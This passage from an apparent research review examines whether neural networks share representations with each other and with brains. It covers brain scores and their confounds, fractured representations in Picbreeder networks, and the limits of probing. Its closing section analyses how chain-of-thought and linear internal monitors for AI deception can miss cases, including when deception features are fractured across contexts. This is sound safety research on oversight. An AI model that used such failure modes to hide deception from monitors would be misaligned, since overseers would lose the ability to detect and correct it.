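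The principle fits some earlier results. Addition modulo 113 is an easy task, and small transformers learn it by either the clock or the pizza procedure. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar across random starts, even as their weights became more different. But the theorems do not support rules over direct fit, because two minimal networks that computed the same smooth fit to the same dense sample would also have to match unit by unit.

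### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

If alignment depends on having the same task, similarity between networks and brains may reflect what they have in common more than the nature of reality. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red. According to Bosch and colleagues, a system's representations depend on its senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings, and two systems align where these overlap. An artificial network's design, training data and objective determine its Umwelt.

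The hypothesis allows for representations that every system shares. For instance, sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. But if each system suits its own circumstances, their other representations should differ systematically, in ways researchers can predict from those circumstances. Under universality, all good systems approach one best representation, so any differences between them should be random errors that shrink as the systems improve.

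Bosch and colleagues offer evidence of three kinds:

- **Species.** Bogong moths have visual neurons that serve as a star compass, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Animals that live in the same place can still differ in these ways.
- **Individuals.** Learning to read produces a specialised region in the visual cortex, and so does extensive childhood experience with Pokémon characters.
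- **Networks.** Many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape, and networks trained for different tasks develop different representations.

The differences between species are certainly adaptive, but they are weaker evidence against Huh and colleagues' claim than they seem, because that claim covers only systems that perform many tasks and receive enough information. A moth's compass meets neither condition. Huh and colleagues also allowed for senses that carry different information. Bosch and colleagues count differences between networks with different random starts as systematic too, although networks do not adapt to their random starts. The strongest support for systematic differences comes from Koepke and colleagues' comparison, where the fine structure was consistent among language models and among vision models but differed between the two groups, a pattern that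 random errors would not produce.

Bosch and colleagues add that nearly all the networks in these comparisons share a human Umwelt, since people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose the categories. Agreement between such networks may therefore reveal one cluster of human-like systems and be weak evidence about all possible systems. Bosch and colleagues propose training networks on other kinds of data, such as smells or echoes, to see where the cluster ends. Researchers would also need to specify in advance which circumstances matter. Otherwise they could attribute any agreement to some hidden overlap in circumstances, just as a defender of direct fit can always find a space in which a new case is close to old ones.

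*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks trained separately on pictures and text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both types of data depict one world and the pairs of examples used in training relate the same states of it. Under these conditions, the two training problems are the same problem in different coordinates. In the paper's experiments, a text network with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts that accompany web images, reached an alignment score of 0.184 with vision models. The highest-scoring ordinary language model, which had 72 billion parameters, reached 0.154. The theorem supports the Platonic claim that a shared world can produce shared representations, but its conditions amount to the kind of overlap that Bosch and colleagues consider decisive.

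### Which object dimensions vision models share

An overall similarity score does not show what networks have in common. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke the representations of 162 vision models into parts and checked which parts recurred across models. They gave each model 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and calculated how similarly the model represented each pair of photographs. They then approximated each model's similarities with 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a value of zero or more. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to its best match in each of the other models, corrected for chance.

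The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. People looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension. They could find no common feature for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. About 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning, or by both meaning and appearance, which matches the evidence that networks agree mainly on broad categories. The universal dimensions also predicted activity in a monkey's visual cortex, and which of three objects people would call the odd one out, better than the other dimensions did.

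Neither a model's size nor its accuracy predicted how universal its dimensions were, though we would expect both to do so if larger and better models approach a single representation. Differences in design had no reliable effect either. The training task did matter in one set of networks with the same design and images, where those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. A model trained only on faces also had less universal dimensions than similar models trained on varied objects. Eight of nine models became more universal when researchers trained them further to match human judgements of similarity. These results fit the Umwelt hypothesis, since the dimensions Mahner and colleagues call universal may be those that suit human purposes. They acknowledge that their models mostly serve tasks people find useful.

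The less universal dimensions are harder to interpret, but they contributed as much to each model's similarities as the universal ones did, so they cannot be dismissed as minor errors. A dimension that people cannot name might still be useful to the model, for example because it tracks a texture or a combination of features. Training the same model again from different random weights would help to distinguish dimensions that reflect the model's circumstances from accidental ones, since only the former should return.

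In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a simpler property that well-performing vision models share. The local intrinsic dimension of a representation is the number of directions in which its points spread out around a typical point. If doubling the radius of a small neighbourhood doubles the number of points inside, the dimension is one, and if it quadruples the number, the dimension is two. Models with a lower local dimension generalised better and were more similar both to the best-performing model and to human brain activity. The relationship weakened when the researchers measured dimension over larger neighbourhoods. These are correlations, and scale could explain all of them, because larger models with more data had lower local dimensions. A lower local dimension would also help a learner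 that predicts from nearby examples, because fewer examples are needed to surround a new case.

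## Does predicting brain activity show that a model works as the brain does?

Yu and colleagues measured how similar vision models are to the brain by testing how well each model predicted brain scans. Many comparisons use this method, and researchers call the result a brain score. Some treat a high score as evidence that a network computes what the brain computes. If they are right, the brain probably also contains whatever researchers find inside the network, whether compact rules or stored cases.

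### From network units to neurons

Researchers calculate a brain score in five steps:

1. Show images to an animal and record its neurons' responses, or scan a person's brain and record the signal from each small block of tissue.
2. Run the same images through a network and record the activity of one layer.
3. For each neuron, use most of the images to fit a weighted sum of the layer's units that predicts the neuron's response.
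4. Use the fitted weights to predict the responses to the remaining images, and compare the predictions with the recordings.
5. Divide the result by the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could get.

The noise ceiling is below 1 because a neuron responds differently each time the same image appears. If 60 per cent of the variation in its responses depends on the image and the rest is noise, no model can explain more than 60 per cent. A model that explains 30 per cent gets a score of 0.5, because the share it explains is divided by the ceiling. Researchers estimate the ceiling by showing each image several times.

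The fitted weights can hide large differences between a network's code and the brain's. Suppose a brain uses the square code for coloured shapes, with one neuron for triangles and one for blue, while a network uses the separate code, with a unit for each combination. Giving the two triangle units a weight of 1 and the others 0 predicts the triangle neuron perfectly, even for new pictures of the same four combinations. A network that had memorised each combination would therefore get a perfect score on a brain with an abstract code. The square code can't predict the separate code this way, because no weighted sum of its two neurons responds only to blue triangles. A brain score shows whether the network contains the information in the recordings in a form that a linear readout can use, but not how the network arranges that information or what else it represents.

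Researchers still have good reasons to fit weights. A network's units rarely match neurons one to one, and *Representation Biases* points out that networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to the features' importance. A comparison without fitted weights can therefore also mislead.

### The evidence for similarity

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects, without using brain data, and compared its activity with that of neurons in monkeys. Elber-Dorozko recounts that the network's highest layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the variance in the responses of individual neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system, about twice as much as the other models they tested. An intermediate layer predicted 51.7 per cent in V4, an earlier stage, and the first and last layers predicted much less there.

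Yamins and Nayebi report that network layers match brain areas in the right order in several domains, including hearing and movement. They argue that networks therefore don't predict brain activity merely because they have so many units. But the match is looser than one-to-one. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* found that predicting a V4 neuron often requires units from two or three layers, and that these layers can differ between natural and synthetic images.

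Networks that recognised objects better also predicted brain activity better. In an early analysis, networks' accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 0.92 with how well they predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Yamins and Nayebi explain such results by contravariance, the principle that hard tasks have few solutions.

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues made a similar case for language in 2021. They tested how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. GPT2-XL, a transformer trained to predict the next word, predicted the recordings best and explained all the explainable variance in one set. Models that were better at predicting words were also better at predicting brain activity, and Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predicting words shapes how the brain understands language. Untrained transformers also predicted the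 recordings surprisingly well.

### Simple confounds in the language results

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. Schrimpf and colleagues had chosen their test data at random, so sentences from the same passage could be split between the training and test data. Brain signals drift slowly for reasons that have little to do with the words, so the recordings for neighbouring sentences resemble each other.

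Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that contains no information about language and represents only which moments are close together in time. It predicts each recording from its neighbours, which is a simple form of direct fit. When the test data were chosen at random, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better. When the researchers instead held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the dummy model's score fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above zero.

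They then tested whether simple features could account for what was left. These were the position of the words in the text, the rate at which words appeared and, for the passages only, word vectors that ignore context.

| Recordings | Share of GPT2-XL's success that closeness in time explains (random test data) | Share that simple features explain (whole texts held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of 10 people reading passages | over 80% | over 85% |
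| Electrode recordings from 5 people reading sentences | over 50% | over 80% |
| Scans of 5 people hearing stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Position and word rate alone explained over 98 per cent of the untrained network's success at predicting brain activity. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues had already explained in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) how an untrained network can contain this information. The network gives each position in a text its own pattern of activity, and when researchers add up the activity for all the words in a sentence, the total grows with the sentence's length.

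The link with word prediction also depended on selecting the test data at random. When whole texts were held out instead, the link was no longer significant among models that take context into account.

Nastase, a co-author of the direct-fit account, reviewed a draft of this work in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that the flaw undermined the 2021 results but warned against dismissing the whole field. He noted that most of the studies he checked had held out continuous stretches of text for testing, and that the link with word prediction had appeared in much larger datasets, including scans of 100 people. Nastase worked on several of those studies, so he has a stake in this. But Hadidi and colleagues also found that only one of 28 studies using other recordings had chosen its test data at random.

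The finding that language models predict brain activity holds up, but it reveals little about how the brain processes language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that transformers predicted activity in many brain areas of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. Some layers predicted better than others, but neither how predictable the words were nor the dimensionality of each layer's representation explained why. The match may come mostly from the meanings of individual words.

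In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained language models to lose their similarity to brain recordings while still modelling language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models. This suggests that language models need some of the information they share with the brain, though they could still use it differently than the brain does.

### Different models with the same score

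*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 vision models with human brain scans. Many models predicted brain activity about equally well although their representations clearly differed, so the researchers suggested that the usual fitting methods may be too flexible. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues) reports that even language models accurately predict visual responses in monkeys. Monkeys have no language, so a language model's success at predicting activity in the human visual cortex is weak evidence that language shapes human vision.

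*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. It then used each model to generate artificial judgements and checked whether the fitting procedure could identify the model that had generated them. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had produced the data.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, suggest another reason for equal scores. They found that the parts of a network that best match the brain are those it shares with other networks. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions barely changed its similarity to the brain. Networks may then score equally because they really do share these dimensions. But if so few dimensions are enough, the score is very weak evidence about the rest of the network,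 where models differ most.

A stricter test can distinguish between models that predict brain activity equally well. *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* reports that several kinds of network predicted the activity of neurons in a motion-sensitive visual area about equally well. When the researchers measured how closely each neuron corresponded to a few individual units, the networks with a hierarchical design showed a closer match.

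### Better recognition without better prediction

More accurate vision models no longer predict the brain better, and some researchers think they predict it worse. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, 2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. A network with 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9 per cent, and the most accurate networks tended to do worse. Linsley, Feng and Serre (*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, 2025) put the turning point on a standard benchmark at about 70 per cent accuracy, where the best models explained about half the neural variance.

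The 2023 study suggests that accurate networks have found useful features that primates ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. To test this, the researchers trained six networks to recognise objects while relying on the parts of each image that people had marked as important. These networks predicted IT better than any of the others. The result suggests that training matters more than design here, and that networks can become more accurate without getting worse at predicting IT.

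Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found a plateau instead of a decline. They trained over 600 models under controlled conditions, and the scores followed

neural score ≈ 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural score ≈ 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The behavioural score measures how closely a model's pattern of confusions between objects matches that of primates. Increasing C from a million to ten million raises the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.44, but the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.47. The behavioural formula approaches a perfect match, though it reaches 0.9 only at about 10³² operations, so its limit is a very long extrapolation. Models can therefore come to make more primate-like errors while their internal match to the brain hardly improves.

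In *scaling brain models*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) extended the work to eight datasets. More accurate models again matched the brain better until the scores levelled off, and models from the software library that Linsley and colleagues had used followed the same curves. The plateau is therefore better established than the decline. The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the weights, and for most datasets these gains had not levelled off. A model's low score may therefore be partly due to a shortage of recordings.

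### Controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers cannot tell from scores on large collections of photographs which features produce a good prediction. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline nearly always comes with fur, so a network that responds to fur could predict the activity of neurons that respond to the outline. The prediction would fail on an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to test models on experiments that vary one feature at a time, as this image does, and argued that networks explain very few of psychology's findings about human vision.

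A defender can point to work, cited by Linsley, Feng and Serre, in which networks predicted human judgements of three-dimensional shape and of which parts of an image stand out. Controlled comparisons can also mislead, because one network's failure shows only that this network lacks something. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, re-examined a claim that some visual reasoning needs feedback connections and found that it might not need them. Still, Bowers and colleagues' main point holds, because a larger collection of photographs with the same correlations would not separate the effects of outline from those of fur.

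### The case of grid cells

A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across its surroundings. In 2018 two teams (Banino and colleagues, and Cueva and Wei) trained recurrent networks to track their position from their own movements. Both reported units with grid-like patterns, which suggested that the brain has grid cells because they work well for navigation.

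Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this conclusion in 2022 by training many networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended on how the researchers encoded the correct position during training. The encoding that worked used artificial place cells, each active around one location and suppressed in a ring around it. The rings also had to be a suitable width.

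Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their mathematical theory of these networks predicts this. When the target has such rings, a periodic pattern is the most efficient way to produce it, and requiring activity to be non-negative favours triangular patterns. This explains why some networks develop grids and others don't. But the explanation depends on the choice of target, so training a network to navigate is not enough to produce grids, and supporters need independent evidence that the brain trains on a similar signal. The case resembles Hasson and colleagues' warning about the sine wave, since part of the pattern researchers found in the network came from how they had set up its training.

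### Physical differences

Even a network with a high brain score differs from a brain in ways that the score doesn't measure.

| | Typical artificial network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Calculates how every weight affects the final error | Changes connections using mostly local signals |
| Recurrence | Often passes activity forward only, in vision models | Has many loops and feedback connections |
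| Signals | Continuous numbers | Brief electrical pulses, called spikes, with noise |
| Energy | Seldom part of the training objective | Tightly limited |
| Learning over time | Trains on shuffled data, then usually stops | Keeps learning from experiences in the order they come |
| Body | Receives data that people collected | Moves and chooses what to sample |

Spikes probably matter least to the dispute over whether networks learn abstract structure or fit their data directly, because a spiking network can implement either a rule or a store of examples. The learning rule matters more, since it helps determine which of the many possible fits a learner finds. Limited energy may act like a penalty on large weights and favour compact solutions. Bosch and colleagues note that processing the whole visual field as sharply as its centre would require a brain about ten times larger, so the brain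 has to discard detail.

Recurrence lets a system apply the same step repeatedly, which helps with rules that must work for inputs of any length. But it may not need to be built in. Linsley, Feng and Serre think an ordinary network might learn equivalent strategies from the right data.

A system that learns continually needs to add new cases without overwriting old ones. It could do this by storing cases separately or by using reusable variables, so continual learning does not clearly favour either account. A learner with a body can test a rule by acting. For example, an animal that has seen two events together can cause one and observe whether the other follows, whereas a network trained on a fixed dataset has only the cases someone collected.

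### Stronger tests

In 2025 Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed the NeuroAI Turing Test. As Yamins and Nayebi describe it, a model passes if its behaviour and internal representations differ from an animal's no more than another individual's do. Researchers can measure how well one animal's neurons predict another's, then require the model to do as well with the same fitting method. A method that is too flexible raises both scores, so it doesn't favour the model.

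Several different models could still pass a test of how well they predict brain activity. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) therefore adds a comparison across regions. Each area of a brain resembles some areas more than others, and a model of an area should reproduce this pattern of similarities. None of the models tested so far has matched the pattern as other brains do.

Neither test shows whether a model and a brain have learned structure, because a model and a brain that had only stored the same cases could also pass. Withholding a combination, as in the cross-condition test, would be more informative. If researchers fit the weights without any blue triangles, a network with the square code still predicts the triangle neuron's response to them. A network with a separate unit for each combination cannot learn the weight for its fourth unit, so it can predict only an average of the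 other responses.

Such a test would compare how the two systems arrange information, but not how they use it. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that researchers should alter models experimentally, as biologists do with laboratory animals. For example, they could suppress the triangle signal in both the network and the animal. If both then confused triangles with circles but still told red from blue, the two systems would also match in how they use the signal.

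## What does a feature found inside a network show?

Toneva proposes altering both a network and an animal internally, because systems that give the same outputs may react differently to such changes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration, comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. People bred one on a website, and gradient descent trained the other.

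### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each of these networks draws only one picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour as three numbers. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, which therefore shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can also plot a hidden unit's activity at every pixel, which lets them follow how the network builds up the skull unit by unit. A language model has far too many possible inputs for researchers to plot its response to all of them.

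The bred network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated the networks that generated them to make the next generation. The networks started small and grew, since mutations could add units as well as change weights. Some units used a repeating function such as a sine, and others used a symmetrical, bump-shaped function. Visitors had no target picture and chose whatever interested them, and they found thousands of striking images this way.

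Kumar and colleagues rearranged the bred network that draws the skull into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers and kinds of unit but random starting weights, to match the skull pixel by pixel. The two skulls look identical, but in the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's hidden units show irregular patchworks, and symmetry is absent for 12 layers and appears only in the output.

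The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. The published examples show each network at its best, but the full set is also available.

A formula with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose a network should output the size of x and ignore its sign. It could do so in either of these ways:

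f(x) = w|x|

f(x) = w₁max(x, 0) + w₂max(−x, 0)

When every weight is 1, the two formulas give the same output for every x. Raising w to 1.5 makes the graph steeper but keeps it symmetrical, while raising w₁ alone makes only the right side steeper. Both formulas fit perfectly, so the loss does not steer gradient descent toward either one.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if separate parts of the network do a job that one part could do, as w₁ and w₂ do here. They call it entangled if a part also affects things it should not, as when changing the hair colour in a generated portrait also changes the leaves behind it. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, possibly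 even in large models. They contrast this hypothesis with "representational optimism", the assumption that better performance brings better representations.

A unified factored representation is also different from a short description. The bred network has a separate control for the jaw, but the shortest program for drawing one skull does not need one, because a single picture contains no evidence that jaws move.

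### Objections to the comparison

These networks are tiny, and each had to reproduce only one picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images, and gradient descent also produced fractured representations in networks made only of ReLU units. But a network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might learn their symmetry because that would make the task easier. Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not run it.

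Another objection is that the trained network may contain orderly features spread across several units, much as groups of neurons in a language model can together represent a circle. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features in the directions along which activity varied most. They also changed many weights at once, in random directions, instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred one still varied in meaningful ways. This makes hidden order unlikely, although they could not search every combination of units.

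The role of human choice is harder to dismiss. People like symmetry, and they chose which pictures became parents. More importantly, varying a weight closely resembles how Picbreeder produced offspring. A line of pictures continued only if its mutants interested someone, so visitors repeatedly selected networks whose weights could change without ruining the picture. The other network was trained by gradient descent, which did not select for this tolerance. The weight test therefore resembles conditions that only the Picbreeder network developed under.

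Kumar and colleagues attribute fracture only partly to gradient descent. In earlier work they cite, the Picbreeder algorithm ran without visitors, with a finished picture as its target, and produced networks with more units and connections than the originals, a possible sign of fracture. They think the order of discovery matters. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between steps 20 and 36, before anything like a face, and later features inherited it. A language model, by contrast, trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it might develop a separate version of arithmetic for calculus.

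The skull experiment also does not test generalisation, because the training data covered every pixel. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most harm where data are sparse, but their comparison shows only what happens when the weights change.

Their evidence from large models is suggestive at best. The language model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. An image generator from March 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These failures fit the hypothesis, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the training data contained fewer such cases. A newer model's success is just as ambiguous, because the model may have unified its procedures or merely learned separate ones for more cases.

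Kumar and colleagues also cite Nikankin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics" as a sign of fracture. Feucht and colleagues later found that such narrow neurons can work together, which weakens this example.

### Rewarding regular activity

In November 2026, Sheppard and colleagues introduced a way to push gradient descent towards more regular representations. They add an auxiliary network, which they call a unified factored organizer, that receives the main network's internal activity, squeezes it through a narrow layer of as few as two units and tries to reconstruct it. The main network then trains to reduce

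total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much the reconstruction matters. Regular activity is easier to reconstruct from a few numbers, so the main network gains by making its activity regular. The researchers rescale the activity first, because otherwise the network could reduce the error just by making all its activity smaller.

The organizer also trains, but mainly on the activity it already reconstructs best, which is eventually only a tenth of the total. If it also learned to reconstruct irregular activity, there would be less pressure on the main network to change.

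Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had more hidden units that showed symmetrical patterns. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The improvement was also judged by eye, without an agreed measure.

The effect on grokking, the delayed generalisation of small transformers, is easier to measure. The task was again division modulo 97. The table shows organizers that worked on attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier symbols. A "per-link" organizer reconstructs one attention link's behaviour across many problems, and a "per-problem" organizer reconstructs all the links in a layer for one problem.

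| Organizer | Weight decay | Median steps to generalise | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Per-link, trained on the most regular activity | Yes | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Per-link, trained on all activity | Yes | 38,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Per-link, never trained | Yes | Not reached | 1 of 8 |
| Per-problem, trained on the most regular activity | Yes | 13,000 | 8 of 8 |
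| Per-problem, never trained | Yes | 33,000 | 8 of 8 |
| None | No | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Per-link, trained on the most regular activity | No | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

The best organizer cut the number of training steps about 12-fold with weight decay and 114-fold without it. These figures cover only the main network's steps, not the extra computation for the organizer. A per-problem organizer with fixed random weights also made training about three times faster, so some of the benefit must come from the narrow layer itself rather than from any regularity the organizer has learned. The narrow layer may force the network to treat different problems in a few shared ways.

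Modular arithmetic also suits the method unusually well, because its solution consists of regular waves. The same pressure toward regularity might hurt performance on tasks where the network must memorize many exceptions, such as irregular verbs. The method has so far worked only in small networks with fixed-length inputs. Even so, it shows that gradient descent can produce more regular representations without human breeders.

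According to Sheppard and colleagues, when researchers cannot make sense of what they find inside a network, their tools may be inadequate, the network may use good variables that are unfamiliar to people, or its representation may be a jumble. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell a jumble from an unfamiliar but good representation.

### What the same variable means on each account

Suppose a linear probe can decode a number's last digit from a language model's activity. This variable has a different interpretation under each account, and the experiments on arithmetic partly support all of them.

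| Account | What the variable is | Support in the case of the last digit | Where it should remain reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit | A trace of the training data | Counts of how often numbers occur in text contain the same wave with period 10. | Near cases the data cover densely |
| Structure learning | Part of an algorithm | Changing a number's position on the line and circles changes the model's sum as predicted. | Wherever the algorithm's steps apply |
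| Compression | A compressed code | One position on a circle serves for 7, 17, 27 and so on. | Where the distinctions it keeps are the ones that matter |
| Umwelt hypothesis | An adaptation to the system's task and circumstances | Networks that add in base 15 have periods of 3, 5 and 15 instead. | Where the task and the form of the input stay similar |

More than one interpretation can be correct. A variable may at first reflect how people write numbers and later become part of a procedure for adding them. The interpretations differ most in what they imply about new cases, so after finding the variable, researchers still need to test the network on such cases.

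Freeborn argues that to understand something, a system needs an internal model that follows real regularities, a stable link between that model and the world, and reliable predictions. Researchers can build such a link with a probe even if the network has no equally stable link of its own. Freeborn expects networks to follow real regularities using variables that differ from those of the subject itself. If so, a probe that finds "force" or "last digit" may be translating several local variables into one that people recognise.

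### How each test can mislead

Decoding is the weakest test. A probe can find information that no training put there. Suppose two inputs, x and y, are each 0 or 1, and a layer contains both of them and one unit with random weights:

h = max(0, 0.9x + 0.7y − 0.8)

No weighted sum of x and y alone gives their XOR, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. But if h is the output of a suitable untrained unit, 1.29x + y − 2.86h gives XOR almost exactly for all four combinations of x and y. A probe could therefore decode XOR from a layer that has learned nothing. A wide untrained layer has many such units, so it allows many such readouts. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on an untrained network, as Hadidi and colleagues did in effect with brain scores.

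Networks also often represent simple features more strongly than other features that matter just as much, so a strong signal isn't necessarily an important one. In the three-neuron code for coloured shapes, a summary that keeps only the two strongest directions can lose XOR, even when the correct answer depends on it.

Causal intervention gives stronger evidence because it shows whether the network's output depends on the activity. It can reveal variables that a network represents but does not use for the task, which may be true of the circle of months in Feucht and colleagues' model.

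Researchers often go further and claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. They can test this with causal abstraction, in which they map parts of the network's activity onto the algorithm's variables, change a variable in the algorithm and the matching activity in the network, and check whether the answers agree. The test can fail badly if any kind of map is allowed.

A network could memorise all 12,769 sums modulo 113 by using one hidden unit for each pair of numbers. Interventions could still confirm the claim that it adds the numbers, stores the sum in a variable S and then outputs S. The test would use a map that assigns each hidden unit the sum of its pair as the value of S. To set S to 20, the experimenter switches off the active unit and switches on one whose pair sums to 20, and the network outputs 20. Every such intervention succeeds, even though the network does no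 addition, because the map already contains the sums. With similar maps, interventions would confirm either the claim that the network uses the clock procedure or the claim that it uses the pizza procedure.

Restricting the map to weighted sums does not solve the problem here, because each pair has its own unit and a weighted sum can group the units by their answers. Fitting the map on some pairs and testing it on others does help, because the units for the test pairs were silent during fitting, so the map has no information about them.

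*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) makes the related theoretical point that different mechanisms inside a causal model can produce the same result under every intervention if researchers can intervene only on variables they observe from outside. The skull networks are a simple example. They give the same colour at every pixel, so only a change inside the network, not a change to the input pixel, can distinguish them.

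Reuse across contexts is a stricter requirement, because a readout or intervention fitted in one set of conditions must also work in others. This rules out the memorised table in the last example. But a network can meet this requirement without having learned anything abstract. Fascianelli and colleagues' quickest networks had an abstract code for shape partly because their inputs already kept shape separate from colour. The contexts tested may also be too similar to show how widely a readout works. Testing it on red and blue shapes, for example, doesn't show whether it works on shapes seen from behind.

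The most direct test of how far a network's competence extends is its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, especially when similarity to the training data would suggest the wrong answer, as in Gray's experiments with a missing rule. But a model may succeed because its training data contained similar cases that the testers did not know about, and success does not show which feature was responsible. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to its representation, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on a game it was able to solve once it could keep its reasoning between moves.

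The most informative test combines an unfamiliar case with an intervention whose result researchers predict beforehand. Liu and colleagues' two-position orbit network would suit this test. For a planet 10 units from the sun, well outside the training range, researchers could increase the represented acceleration by 1. With a time step of 0.2, Newton's equations imply that the network's prediction of the planet's next position should shift by 0.04. If it did, the network would be using the variable as a force even at that distance.

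### Will a monitor built on a feature hold up?

These questions matter in practice because companies want to use internal features to detect misbehaviour by AI systems. People now monitor a language model mostly by reading its outputs and the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worry that this monitoring will catch less misbehaviour in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

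Lindsey's team has therefore shifted its focus from reverse-engineering whole networks to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. A monitor can work without a complete account of the network, but it needs a feature that keeps its meaning in situations the developers did not anticipate.

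A small extension of Yang and colleagues' calculation for coloured shapes shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers train a linear monitor on deceptive and honest behaviour in financial tasks, then use it on programming tasks. Let α be the cosine of the angle between the direction that separates deceptive from honest activity in finance and the corresponding direction in programming. If the monitor's threshold allows false alarms on 1 per cent of honest programming tasks, and the noise is normal, the share of deceptive cases it misses is

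missed ≈ Φ(2.33 − αd/σ)

where d is the distance between honest and deceptive activity in programming tasks, σ is the noise along the monitor's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses d = 4σ.

| Cosine between the two directions (α) | Deceptive cases missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 47% |
| 0 | 99% |

A partly shared direction would miss nearly half the cases, even though it would look like good evidence of an abstract feature in many experiments. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that someone has adjusted the threshold using honest programming tasks, which nobody would have done in a completely new situation.

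If a "deception" feature is one variable that the model uses whenever it deceives, a monitor for that feature could work in many situations. If the model has a fractured representation, with one mechanism for hiding a financial loss and another for hiding a failed software test, a monitor for one may miss the other completely. Features can also be entangled with unrelated abilities that depend on the same activity, so developers who suppress a feature to prevent deception may impair those abilities too.

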